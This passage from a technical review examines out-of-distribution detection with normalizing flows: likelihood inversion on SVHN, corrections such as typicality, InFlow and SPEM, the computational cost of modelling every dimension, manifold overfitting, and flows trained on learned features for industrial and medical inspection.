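Zhang and colleagues, in their work on divergence guarantees, showed that it is easy to push unfamiliar images into that range. They doubled the contrast of SVHN, which left the digits readable. Under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihoods of the altered images coincided with those of CIFAR-10, so neither a threshold nor the typicality test could separate the two datasets. The manipulation also affected likelihood ratios. This is some of the clearest evidence that contrast, which has nothing to do with what an image depicts, can determine where its likelihood falls.

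They also moved latent vectors of unfamiliar images onto the shell where Gaussian samples lie and ran the flow backwards. The resulting pictures looked much like the originals, so the length of a latent vector is no more reliable than the likelihood for detecting unfamiliar images.

Their alternative tests a group of images by the pattern of its latent vectors. A well-fitted flow turns familiar images into something close to standard Gaussian noise. An invertible map preserves the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, so unfamiliar images that differ enough from the familiar ones can't also turn into that noise. They fit a Gaussian to the group's latent vectors, measure its divergence from the standard Gaussian, and report AUROCs near 1 for almost every pair.

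Jiang and colleagues project a group's latent vectors onto 50 random directions instead of fitting a Gaussian. For each direction, they compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, between the group's projections and those of the training images, then average the results. Random directions help because they can reveal correlations that don't show up in individual latent values. For example, if two latent values each have variance 1 but a correlation of 0.8, each looks normal by itself, while their difference divided by √2 has variance 0.2 instead of 1.

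Their tests on RealNVP with groups of ten gave these AUROCs:

| Trained on / tested against | Typicality | Gaussian divergence | Random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
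| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The divergence method fails on SVHN here, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' own results. Small groups may be the reason, since ten images can't determine the 4.7 million separate entries in a covariance matrix for 3,072 latent values. Random projections never score below 0.5 in the table. However, Jiang and colleagues found that all these methods performed close to chance on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

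Group tests don't remove low-level statistics. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that edges survive in a flow's latent vectors, and a group test probably detects a group of house-number images through such shared patterns.

InFlow also relies on a group test, although Kumar and colleagues call the mechanism "attention". They multiply the log-scale and shift of every coupling layer by a switch c, which is either 1 or 0. The flow runs normally when c = 1, but when c = 0 every layer copies its input, so the latent vector is the image itself, the volume term is zero and the score is the Gaussian density of the raw pixels. The networks that produce the log-scales end in a function that never returns a negative number, so the volume term can't be negative when c = 1. This helps familiar images score higher than images for which c = 0.

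To set the switch, they compress each of 50 test images and 250 familiar ones to 32 numbers. They measure the distance between the two groups with the maximum mean discrepancy, then shuffle the images between the groups 100 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a larger distance, they set c to 0 for all 50 test images.

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, InFlow had an AUROC of 1 against SVHN, CelebA, MNIST, FashionMNIST, random noise and single-colour images, but 0.556 against Tiny ImageNet. Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower score to object classes that the two datasets share and to detail lost when they shrank the images.

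These figures mostly measure the switch. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should wrongly turn off 5% of familiar groups. If those land at the bottom of the ranking and the rest score like the training images, the AUROC for new familiar images should be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, which is what a model trained on CelebA scored on new CelebA images. The comparison is also uneven, because InFlow tests 50 images together and competing methods test one at a time. InFlow's success doesn't show that it corrects the flow's likelihood, because the test determines the decision before the flow runs.

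### Adding noise to the house numbers

Kim and Yoon reasoned that if the house numbers in SVHN score too high because they have low entropy, raising their entropy should lower their scores. They trained Glow models on CIFAR-10 and CelebA and added Gaussian noise only to the SVHN images, with a standard deviation σ between 0.001 and 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The AUROC rose steadily with σ and was close to 1 once σ exceeded about 0.01, or 2.6 of the 256 brightness levels.

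They also prove a lower bound. If Q is the unfamiliar distribution and Q′ its noisy version, the average log-likelihood of familiar data exceeds that of Q′ by at least

$$\frac{D}{2}\log\left(e^{2H(Q)/D}+2\pi e\sigma^2\right)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|p)$$

The first term is a lower bound on the entropy of Q′, which follows from a standard inequality for sums of independent variables. The last two terms add up to the average negative log-likelihood of familiar images under the model.

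The bound's numerical value makes the experiment look less surprising. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise alone has that much entropy per dimension at σ = 0.0104. At any larger σ, the bound guarantees that a Glow with that score gives noisy images a lower average likelihood than CIFAR-10, whatever the images show. Kim and Yoon used a different Glow, but their AUROC levelled off at a σ very close to 0.0104.

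The experiment confirms that entropy can override everything else, but it is weaker evidence about why clean house-number images score high. Noise also makes pixels hard to predict from their neighbours, so the same result would follow from the local-prediction explanation. Kim and Yoon do rule out one alternative, that any loss of content helps detection, by citing earlier work in which turning unfamiliar images into a constant colour made the inversion worse.

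### Scaling the noise by similarity

A real detector doesn't know which images are unfamiliar, so it can't add noise only to those. Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM (Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation), uses a second network to decide how much noise each image gets:

1. It runs every familiar training image through a ResNet-152, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and stores the resulting feature vectors. It clips unusually large features, a technique called ReAct.
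2. For a new image, it finds the highest cosine similarity λ between the image's features and any stored vector.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the pixels, with α = 0.4.
4. It scores the noisy image by the flow's log-likelihood.

For example, an image with λ = 0.95 gets noise of 0.02, about 5 brightness levels, while one with λ = 0.80 gets four times as much. The difference adds 2 bits of noise entropy per dimension, or 6,144 bits per image, nearly twice the margin by which house numbers outscored photographs in Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow.

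SPEM needs no further training and no labels for the familiar images. Kim and Yoon used the same α for every pair in their main comparison, although they examined its effect on the test pairs themselves. The results varied little for α between 0.3 and 0.5.

### Ten pairs on one residual flow

They compared SPEM with the main corrections on the same residual flow. In the table, "Noise only" is a version of SPEM that gives the flow the noise without the image, and "Similarity only" ranks images by λ without the flow. All values are AUROCs for single images.

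| Trained on / tested against | Likelihood | Complexity (PNG) | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | Mixture | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.892 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.878 | 0.795 | 0.855 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.446 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
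| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.702 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.849 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
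| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 0.685 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The three real inversions all have SVHN as the unfamiliar set, and nearly every correction repairs them at least partly. The exception is the likelihood ratio on CelebA, which raises the AUROC from 0.016 only to 0.446. The corrections' broad success is good evidence that something unrelated to content was raising the scores of SVHN images.

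In the last row, the plain likelihood gets the ranking almost perfectly right, but the complexity correction and the likelihood ratio both reverse it. The likelihood ratio reverses it more thoroughly, at 0.087. Scoring by the distance of the latent vector from the Gaussian shell does even worse on this pair, at 0.006.

Which dataset pairs a correction harms also depends on the flow, so a correction that is safe with one flow may not be safe with another. When Kim and Yoon repeated the comparison with Glow, the damage on MNIST against FashionMNIST disappeared, and the complexity correction scored 0.971 and the likelihood ratio 0.988. Both corrections instead did damage on SVHN against CIFAR-10, where the plain likelihood scored 0.992, the complexity correction 0.527 and the likelihood ratio 0.108.

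Changes to training can also make detection worse. Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, trained RealNVP on Tiny ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's usual classes. The plain likelihood had an AUROC of about 0.78. Adding Kirichenko and colleagues' objective for lowering the likelihood of unfamiliar images reduced it to 0.74, and adding their cycle-mask as well reduced it to 0.70. This was a small benchmark without careful tuning, so the drop may be due more to the training than to the ideas.

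FashionMNIST against MNIST, one of the two standard examples of inversion, isn't inverted in the table. Its likelihood AUROC is 0.880 with the residual flow, and Glow gave 0.736 in the same study. Kirichenko and colleagues' Glow had scored 0.133 on this pair. The residual flow can't fully explain the change, because Glow's score also rose above 0.5. Their image preparation could explain the difference, as could the small size of their Glow. Kim and Yoon still list the pair among the widely recognized failures, along with CIFAR-10 against CelebA at 0.635.

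### How much does the flow contribute to SPEM?

SPEM is the only correction in the table that does well on all ten pairs, but similarity alone does at least as well on nine of them. On the tenth, SVHN against CIFAR-100, SPEM is ahead by 0.0003. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and don't claim that SPEM beats similarity. They regard comparing SPEM with the plain likelihood on the same flow as fair, because it shows how changing the entropy affects the ranking.

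In the noise-only version, the flow never receives the image, yet its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is 0.994. This is possible because the strength of the noise already encodes the similarity, and the 3,072 Gaussian noise values are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 1.3%. A flow that gives lower likelihood to stronger noise therefore ranks the inputs in almost the same order as λ does, but with more computation.

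Kim and Yoon see the result as a sign that entropy governs the likelihood more than content does. They also work out when dropping the image should help. Let C be the original gap in average log-likelihood between familiar and unfamiliar images, which is negative for an inverted pair, and let Δ be the increase in SPEM's gap when the flow gets only the noise. Under assumptions about how sharply the log density can curve, summarized by a constant K,

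$$|\Delta+C|\le \frac{DK}{2}\left(\sigma_P^2+\sigma_Q^2\right)$$

where σ_P and σ_Q are the noise levels for familiar and unfamiliar images. With little noise, Δ is close to −C, so leaving out the image removes the inversion that came with it. This is consistent with entropy dominating the score, but a test without images can't show how much their content matters when they are present.

A controlled test addressed the worry that SPEM merely passes on the similarity. It replaced λ with random numbers drawn around 0.65 for familiar images and 0.60 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05. These numbers alone separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.76. SPEM used them only to set the noise, and a flow trained on SVHN then scored the noisy images.

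| Tested against | Random similarity alone | SPEM with random similarity | Plain likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.759 | 0.816 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.995 |
| CelebA | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.999 |

The random numbers are unrelated to the individual image, so the gain must come from the flow. Kim and Yoon correctly conclude that similarity is not a strict ceiling for SPEM, but the last column, from their main comparison, weakens the point. The same kind of flow detects these images almost perfectly without added noise, so poorly chosen noise hid most of what the likelihood could already do. The likelihood also ranks all three pairs correctly. On an inverted pair, the flow's likelihood would pull the ranking the wrong way.

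A more realistic test used MNIST-C, a set of digits with 15 kinds of corruption. SPEM beat similarity on most of them, but its largest gain, for changes in brightness, was only from 0.983 to 0.992. Similarity did better on rotated, rescaled and shifted digits, with its largest lead on rescaled ones (0.788 against 0.768). This fits Kim and Yoon's theory, since moving a digit hardly changes its entropy, but the results also show that the flow contributes little.

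The choice of feature network made a larger difference. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, SPEM scored 0.964 with ResNet-50 features, 0.862 with ResNet-101 and 0.921 with ResNet-152, all with the same type of flow. Removing feature clipping lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-100 against SVHN from 0.936 to 0.847. A nearest-neighbour detector on ResNet-152 features, without a flow, scored 0.867.

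## What it costs to model every dimension

SPEM takes its similarity score from a network that reduces each image to a short list of features. A flow can't do this, because a map that discards a dimension has no inverse. If a layer replaced two pixels by their average, the pairs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) would both become 0.5, and you couldn't tell which pair had gone in. The layer's Jacobian also wouldn't be square, so it would have no determinant. A flow for 32-by-32 colour images therefore has 3,072 latent values, and one for 256-by-256 images has 196,608.

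### A cheap determinant and expensive networks

Computing the determinant of a general D-by-D matrix takes on the order of D³ operations, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ for 3,072 dimensions and 7.6 × 10¹⁵ for 196,608. At the larger size, the matrix has 39 billion entries, which fill 155 gigabytes at four bytes each, and computing them requires one pass of differentiation per dimension. Training would repeat all this for every image at every step.

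A coupling layer's log-determinant is the sum of its log-scales, one for each value it transforms, so the work of computing it grows linearly with D. At the first scale of a Glow for CIFAR-10, the sum has 1,536 terms. Each 1×1 convolution requires a matrix determinant, but the matrix is only c-by-c, where c is the number of channels. Kingma and Dhariwal reduced this computation from order c³ to order c by storing the matrix in factored form, and measured no large difference in running time. Once training ends, the determinant is the same for every image, so it adds little computation to scoring.

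Nearly all the computation goes into the neural networks that produce the scales and shifts. In Glow, each network has three convolutional layers, with 512 channels in the two hidden ones. These sizes imply that the network in one step at the first CIFAR-10 scale takes 88 million multiplications, and that the networks in all 96 steps take about 4 billion, which is still fewer than computing one general determinant would take.

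### Simple layers have to be deep

Keeping the determinant easy to compute limits what each layer can do. An affine coupling layer copies part of its input unchanged and can only scale and shift the rest. If a flow consists of one such layer on top of a Gaussian, every transformed pixel has a Gaussian distribution given the copied pixels. The flow can't represent a pixel that is either black or white but never grey, however large the network inside the layer. *FARMER* (2025), a paper on a flow-based image generator, likewise says that the expressiveness of invertible transformations limits what flows can represent.

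Stacking layers relaxes the limit. *STARFlow* proves this for affine autoregressive layers, the kind used in the transformer-based TARFlow. With two layers that run through the image in opposite directions, the values between the layers act as hidden variables. Each pixel then follows a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians, which can approximate any continuous distribution. Only the last pixel in the sequence remains a single Gaussian, and a third layer removes that exception. The proof puts no limit on the size of the networks, so it doesn't establish how large they must be for a good approximation.

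Kingma and Dhariwal report that their model of 256-by-256 faces has about 200 million parameters and 600 convolutional layers, which "makes it expensive to train". The model has six scales of 32 steps, and each step's coupling network has three convolutions, which accounts for 576 of those layers. Shallower models did worse at learning how distant parts of a face relate.

*Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, the TARFlow paper, compares versions of its model by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). With similar training compute, the FID on ImageNet64 was 25.3 for the standard model, 50.3 for a version with channel-wise coupling layers and 81.5 for one that could only shift. A version with a single autoregressive block did no better than random guessing, at 267. These figures measure generation, not detection,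 but they show why a designer can't simply pick the most convenient invertible layer.

### Memory, and what the early exits save

Training needs more memory than scoring. To compute gradients, the software normally stores each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass reaches that layer. In the face model, a hidden layer at the first scale holds 128 × 128 × 512 values, or 8.4 million. At four bytes per value, the hidden layers across all 192 steps take about 2.9 gigabytes per image. Scoring needs no gradients, so the software can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. The largest hidden layer takes 34 megabytes, not counting the weights.

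Kingma and Dhariwal could fit only one image per GPU at this resolution. They also used gradient checkpointing, which stores some intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Because a flow's layers are invertible, a program can save more memory by recomputing each layer's input from its output, so the memory needed doesn't grow with depth. This takes extra computation and introduces some rounding error. Kingma and Dhariwal mentioned it as a future option.

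Memory still constrains more recent work. *Wavelet Flow For Extragalactic Foreground Simulations* (2025) models astronomical maps with a modified Glow at each of eight resolution levels. It cut the training batch from 512 maps to 64 over the four finest levels so that the batches would fit on a GPU.

Glow and RealNVP reduce computation by letting some latent values skip the later scales. In the six-scale face model, the first scale processes 196,608 values, the second 98,304 and the last 6,144. The total across all six scales is about a third of what it would be if every value passed through every scale.

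This doesn't discard anything. The 98,304 values that leave after the first scale have passed through only 32 of the 192 steps, but their density counts in full toward the likelihood. Counting them in full is bad for detection, since Schirrmeister and colleagues detected house numbers far better with Glow's final scale, which holds only a quarter of the latent values, than with the full likelihood.

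### Training time for Glow and its successors

Kingma and Dhariwal trained the face model on five machines with eight GPUs each, but their paper doesn't give the training time. *Wavelet Flow* (Yu, Derpanis and Brubaker, 2020) estimates it at 6,700 GPU hours, or about a week on 40 GPUs, based on the released logs and details that Glow's lead author had posted. The table compares the paper's estimates for Glow with the training times for Wavelet Flow.

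| Training images | Dimensions | Glow (GPU hours) | Wavelet Flow (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN bedrooms, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 3,700 | 572 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | no estimate | 822 |
| CelebA-HQ faces, 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 6,700 | 430 |
| CelebA-HQ faces, 1024 × 1024 | 3,145,728 | impractical | 672 |

Wavelet Flow also keeps every dimension. It uses a wavelet transform to split an image into a half-size copy and a set of detail coefficients, then repeatedly splits the copy the same way until a single pixel remains. The transform preserves volume and the number of values. A separate flow models the details at each level given the coarser image, and the log-likelihoods of the levels add up to that of the image. The flows train independently, so they can train in parallel, and they are small enough to train in larger batches.

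Wavelet Flow's likelihoods are close to Glow's, at 3.78 bits per dimension compared with Glow's 3.81 on ImageNet64, and 2.41 compared with 2.38 on LSUN bedrooms. However, its generated faces are less coherent and sometimes have eyes of different colours. The table also shows that dimension alone is a poor guide to training time. Wavelet Flow took less time to train on faces with three million dimensions than on ImageNet photographs with 12,288, probably because ImageNet is much larger and more varied. For the largest images, it also trained on patches at the finest levels. Yu and colleagues attribute the heavy computation needed to train earlier flows only partly to invertibility and preserved dimensionality, and their results support this view.

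Transformers have since made flows much larger. The TARFlow that reached 2.99 bits per dimension on ImageNet64 splits each image into 1,024 patches of 2 × 2 pixels and passes them through eight blocks of eight attention layers. Its parameter count, calculated from its published dimensions, is about 450 million, roughly four times that of a Glow for the same images. The same calculation gives 1.26 billion for a wider TARFlow trained on 256-by-256-pixel images, which agrees with the 1.3 billion that *STARFlow* reports. STARFlow's own models have 1.4 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 400 million images at that resolution, though they model a compressed version of each image instead of its pixels.

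### The cost of scoring one image

A detector needs training only once but has to score every input it receives. Glow's published speed is for generation, which takes about 130 milliseconds for a 256-by-256 image on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and about 550 on an older K80. Scoring should take about as long, because a coupling layer runs the same network in both directions. At 130 milliseconds per image, scoring about 190 million images would take the same 6,700 GPU hours as training, assuming similar GPUs.

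For an autoregressive flow, generation speed is a much weaker guide to scoring speed. TARFlow has to generate an image's patches one after another in each block, but when it scores an image it already has all the patches and can process them in parallel. Based on the layer sizes, scoring a 64-by-64 image takes somewhat over half a trillion multiplications, roughly 20 times as many as Glow needs. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, counting both multiplications and additions, would finish in about a hundredth of a second, which is fast enough for many filters.

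Tightening the bound on a flow's likelihood takes more compute, because each additional sample of dequantization noise requires another pass through the flow. Ho and colleagues used 16,384 samples per image, which multiplied the compute needed to score each image by 16,384.

### Flows that estimate the volume term

Some flows avoid the restrictions of coupling layers by giving up the exact determinant. A layer of a residual flow, the type that Kim and Yoon used in their main comparison, computes x + g(x). It is invertible if g always brings points closer together, by at least some fixed factor. Writing J for the Jacobian of g, the layer's contribution to the volume term is an infinite series:

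$$\log\det(I+J)=\operatorname{Tr}(J)-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(J^2)}{2}+\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(J^3)}{3}-\cdots$$

Stopping after a fixed number of terms biases the estimate. If a layer shrinks every direction to a tenth, so that J = −0.9I, the exact value is log 0.1 ≈ −2.303 per dimension, while the first ten terms give −2.119. The difference is 0.27 bits per dimension, a quarter of the likelihood gap that Nalisnick and colleagues measured between house numbers and photographs, and errors can add up over a flow's many layers. To avoid this bias, residual flows stop at a random term and divide each term by the probability of reaching it. The estimate is then correct on average but varies from one run to the next.

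The traces also have to be estimated, and continuous flows have the same problem. According to Cao and colleagues, computing an exact trace takes D differentiations, which is impractical for a large network. Hutchinson's estimator instead draws a random vector ε and computes εᵀJε. If the entries of ε are independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, the products of different entries average to zero, leaving only the sum of J's diagonal, which is the trace. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), each draw gives a + d plus or minus (b + c). The average over draws is therefore correct, but each draw is off by b + c in one direction or the other. Cao and colleagues report that fewer than ten draws are usually enough.

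A continuous flow has to repeat this at every step from the image back to the noise. With 100 steps and one draw per step, scoring an image takes 100 evaluations of the network and 100 products with its Jacobian. Computing the trace exactly in 3,072 dimensions would take 307,200 products. Cao and colleagues call these repeated evaluations a major concern when using continuous flows for OOD detection.

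Training can take much less computation than this suggests. Flow matching picks a noise vector x₀ and an image x₁, chooses a point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to output the velocity x₁ − x₀ at that point. Each training example requires one network evaluation and no trace. Using the trained model as a detector may still take a lot of computation.

### Most of the likelihood describes fine detail

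Full dimensionality also creates a statistical problem, which a faster GPU wouldn't reduce. Glow's 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 add up to about 10,300 bits per image. Giving a perfect density model the class label of each image would shorten its average code by at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, since there are ten classes. An image has more semantic content than its class label, but even a 100-character caption takes only 800 bits at 8 bits per character. Most of the remaining bits describe exact pixel values.

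Maximum likelihood weights all bits equally. Improving the prediction of texture by 0.01 bits per dimension saves 31 bits per image, more than nine times what the class label could save. A flow can therefore steadily improve on its training objective while learning little that would help distinguish a truck from a house number.

The noise added during training can take up even more of the likelihood. To generate good samples, TARFlow has to be trained with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of about 6.4 brightness levels. This noise has an entropy of 4.7 bits per dimension, more than the 2.99 bits per dimension TARFlow uses to encode a clean ImageNet64 image. The flow has to model the noise in all 12,288 dimensions, although the noise carries no information about the image.

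### Manifold overfitting

If images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, maximum likelihood has a deeper problem. Take points in a plane that all lie on the line x₂ = 0, with x₁ drawn from a standard Gaussian. Fit a Gaussian with standard deviation a along the line and ε across it. The average log-likelihood is

$$-\log 2\pi-\log a-\frac{1}{2a^2}-\log\varepsilon$$

The best value for a is 1, and setting a = 2 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.32 nats. But reducing ε by 28% more than makes up for that loss. ε can keep shrinking, and the likelihood grows without limit as it approaches zero, whether or not a is correct.

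Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, call this manifold overfitting. They prove that, for surfaces in general, a sequence of full-dimensional densities can have likelihoods that grow without bound on the surface while converging to the wrong distribution over it. When this happens, the model learns where the data lie but not how often each kind occurs.

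The incentive to narrow the density around the data surface grows with the number of dimensions. Kim and colleagues estimated that the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 is 0.004 times the number of pixel values per image, or about 12. If that were right, 3,060 directions would lead off the surface, and making the density 1% narrower in all of them would gain 31 nats per image. That gain could outweigh an error of 30 nats in the distribution along the surface.

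Dequantization prevents the likelihood from diverging on stored images, but a flow can still raise its likelihood by fitting the density tightly around the data, down to the width of the noise. With pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0023. To produce a standard Gaussian, a flow must stretch space about 440 times in a direction where only this noise varies, but only 2 times in a direction where images have a standard deviation of 0.5. This uneven stretching makes the inverse numerically fragile. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* suggests that this is why a TARFlow trained with dequantization noise alone had constant numerical problems and could not generate sensible images. With the wider Gaussian noise used in that paper, the factor of 440 falls to about 20.

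Manifold overfitting doesn't by itself explain why house numbers score higher than photographs. In the example of the line, any point off the line loses density as ε shrinks, so a detector would get better at rejecting it. House numbers presumably lie off the surface of CIFAR-10 photographs, so a flow that behaved exactly the same way would reject them. It is also uncertain whether images lie on a lower-dimensional surface at all, since Guth and colleagues found that some can vary in every dimension.

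### The objection from anomaly detection, and the case for paying

In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2021) count it as a drawback that flows don't reduce dimension. They consider this an argument against using flows on images, whose effective dimension is much lower than the number of pixels. The figures above support their objection as far as computing resources are concerned, but the evidence on detection is more mixed. Kim and colleagues' flow worked well on a table with 1,555 columns, and reducing images to 30 components weakened the inversion against SVHN without removing it. The choice of dimensions to keep therefore probably matters more than their number.

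One good reason to still model every dimension is that coupling and autoregressive flows compute the exact density of each noisy input, whereas a VAE gives only a bound.

A flow's latent vector contains the whole input, so a user can examine a suspicious image by changing some of its latent values and decoding the result. Kingma and Dhariwal did this with photographs of faces, changing attributes such as hair colour. But being able to do this doesn't show that the input resembles the training data, because an invertible map can encode and restore any input.

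For a detector, the most important reason to keep every dimension is that a discarded one may be the one that shows the anomaly. A detector using the two-pixel flow from the beginning flags the pair (0.2, 0.8) but not (0.2, 0.2). A detector that keeps only the first pixel gives both pairs the same score, so no threshold can separate them. The same could happen on real images with a faulty sensor, a compression artefact or a hairline crack, which may change fine detail but leave the subject of the picture unchanged.

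## Running the flow on learned features or fewer dimensions

Some researchers accept the risk of missing such details and argue against training the flow on pixels. They first run each image through a pretrained network, which turns it into a list of numbers called features or an embedding, and then train the flow on those. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason, which is that density models of pixels often capture low-level statistics, whereas features can represent what an image means.

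### The embedding experiment

Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on data sets where their pixel flows had failed. They passed the images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and kept 1,792 features per image. They then trained a RealNVP with eight coupling layers on the features of one data set and tested it on the features of two others. Because the features have no spatial layout, this flow used fully connected networks, without checkerboard masks or convolutions.

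| Trained on / tested against | AUROC, pixels | AUROC, features |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.063 | above 0.999 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | above 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.560 | above 0.999 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.990 | above 0.999 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | above 0.999 |

When flows are trained on learned features, each one gives its own training set the higher likelihood. A fixed advantage for simple images can't produce that pattern, so each flow must have learned something specific to its training set.

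The flow performs weakly on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where it still ranks the house number above the photograph in about 27% of pairs. This may be because CIFAR-10 features spread over ten kinds of object while house-number features are all much alike, which would give SVHN an entropy advantage in feature space too. ImageNet features can separate this pair better, since Kim and Yoon's similarity score reached 0.995 on it with a different classifier and no flow.

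Kirichenko and colleagues credit the semantic content of the features. They point out that 1,792 dimensions is only a modest cut from 3,072, so high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels. But the experiment also replaced convolutions with fully connected networks, a change that had helped Schirrmeister and colleagues' Glow on FashionMNIST. Kim and colleagues' component experiment partly controls for both the lower dimension and the fully connected networks. Their fully connected RealNVP modelled 1,024 components computed from pixels, fewer than EfficientNet's features, and still showed the inversion against SVHN. The content of the features therefore seems to matter more than their number. "Semantic" may still be too strong, because features that help to classify ImageNet photographs can also record texture and colour.

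Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two tables of particle-physics measurements, whose columns they consider higher-level than pixels. After filtering, one table had 15 columns and the other 50. For each table, they trained a flow on each class of event, signal and background, and tested it on the other. The AUROCs ranged from 0.707 to 0.876. The flows therefore gave the event from the training class the higher likelihood in most pairs, but the likelihoods of the two classes overlapped a good deal.

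### Patch features in industrial inspection

A factory can't inspect metal castings with a single feature vector that describes only the overall subject of a photograph, because a pit or blister may occupy a few dozen pixels. Inspection methods therefore take features at many positions in the image, including some from early network layers, which keep finer detail.

*PatchFlow* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how these methods developed. DifferNet put RealNVP's coupling layers on top of features from AlexNet, an early image classifier, and recognized defective products well but located the defects poorly. CS-Flow added a stronger extractor and let features from different scales interact inside the flow. CFLOW-AD also gave the flow an encoding of each feature's position, so its density could depend on where in the picture a feature occurs. FastFlow took its features from transformers.

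PatchFlow itself works in four steps:

1. A pretrained network with fixed weights computes feature maps at several depths, for copies of the image at three sizes.
2. At each position, the method combines the features of a small neighbourhood, enlarges the deeper maps to match the shallower ones, and joins everything into one long vector.
3. A single fully connected layer shortens this vector and adapts it to industrial images, which look unlike the photographs that the network was trained on.
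4. A flow maps each position's vector to a standard Gaussian. Positions with low density show where the defect is.

The method detected images containing defects with an AUROC of 0.993 on MVTec AD, a benchmark of industrial product photographs, and 0.965 on VisA, a second benchmark. It correctly classified 95.8% of a private set of die-casting images, although it had seen no defective parts in training. The paper describes earlier flow-based detectors as slow and computationally demanding, and its method uses narrower networks inside the coupling layers to reduce the computation.

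*Multi-Flow* (2025), which inspects products from several camera angles, likewise trains its flow on the output of a frozen extractor, because flows trained on raw images do worse at this task. These results support using features, but they don't show that features prevent the inversion. The familiar images all show one type of product, and a scratch or pit often adds detail to a smooth surface, so many defective images wouldn't get a higher likelihood from being simpler, even if the flow were trained on raw images.

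### Medical scans, generated images and galaxies

Lotfi and colleagues take their features from the classifier that the detector is meant to protect. They combine the outputs of all five stages of a small ResNet, divide the vector by its length, and pass it to a flow with four coupling layers. The classifier doesn't change, which matters in hospitals if regulators have approved one particular version.

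Their first test used a classifier of abdominal organs trained on CT slices in the axial orientation. The flow had an AUROC of 0.938 over all the unfamiliar sets combined. It detected skin photographs, retinal images and microscope slides perfectly, and chest X-rays almost perfectly, at 0.990. Slices of the same organs in the other two orientations were harder to detect, at 0.782 and 0.858.

The second test, on three-dimensional MRI scans of adults with brain tumours, is closer to clinical use. The overall AUROC was 0.846, but it varied widely with the kind of change:

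| Unfamiliar scans | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Abdomen or lumbar spine | 1.000 |
| Added noise or motion artefacts | 1.000 |
| Children with brain tumours | 0.805 |
| Healthy adults | 0.627 |
| Reduced resolution | 0.616 |
| Patients from sub-Saharan Africa | 0.601 |
| Stroke patients | 0.590 |

A tumour classifier should refuse a stroke patient's scan, but the detector barely does better than guessing on such scans. At a threshold that caught 95% of all the unfamiliar scans, it would also have flagged 68% of the familiar ones.

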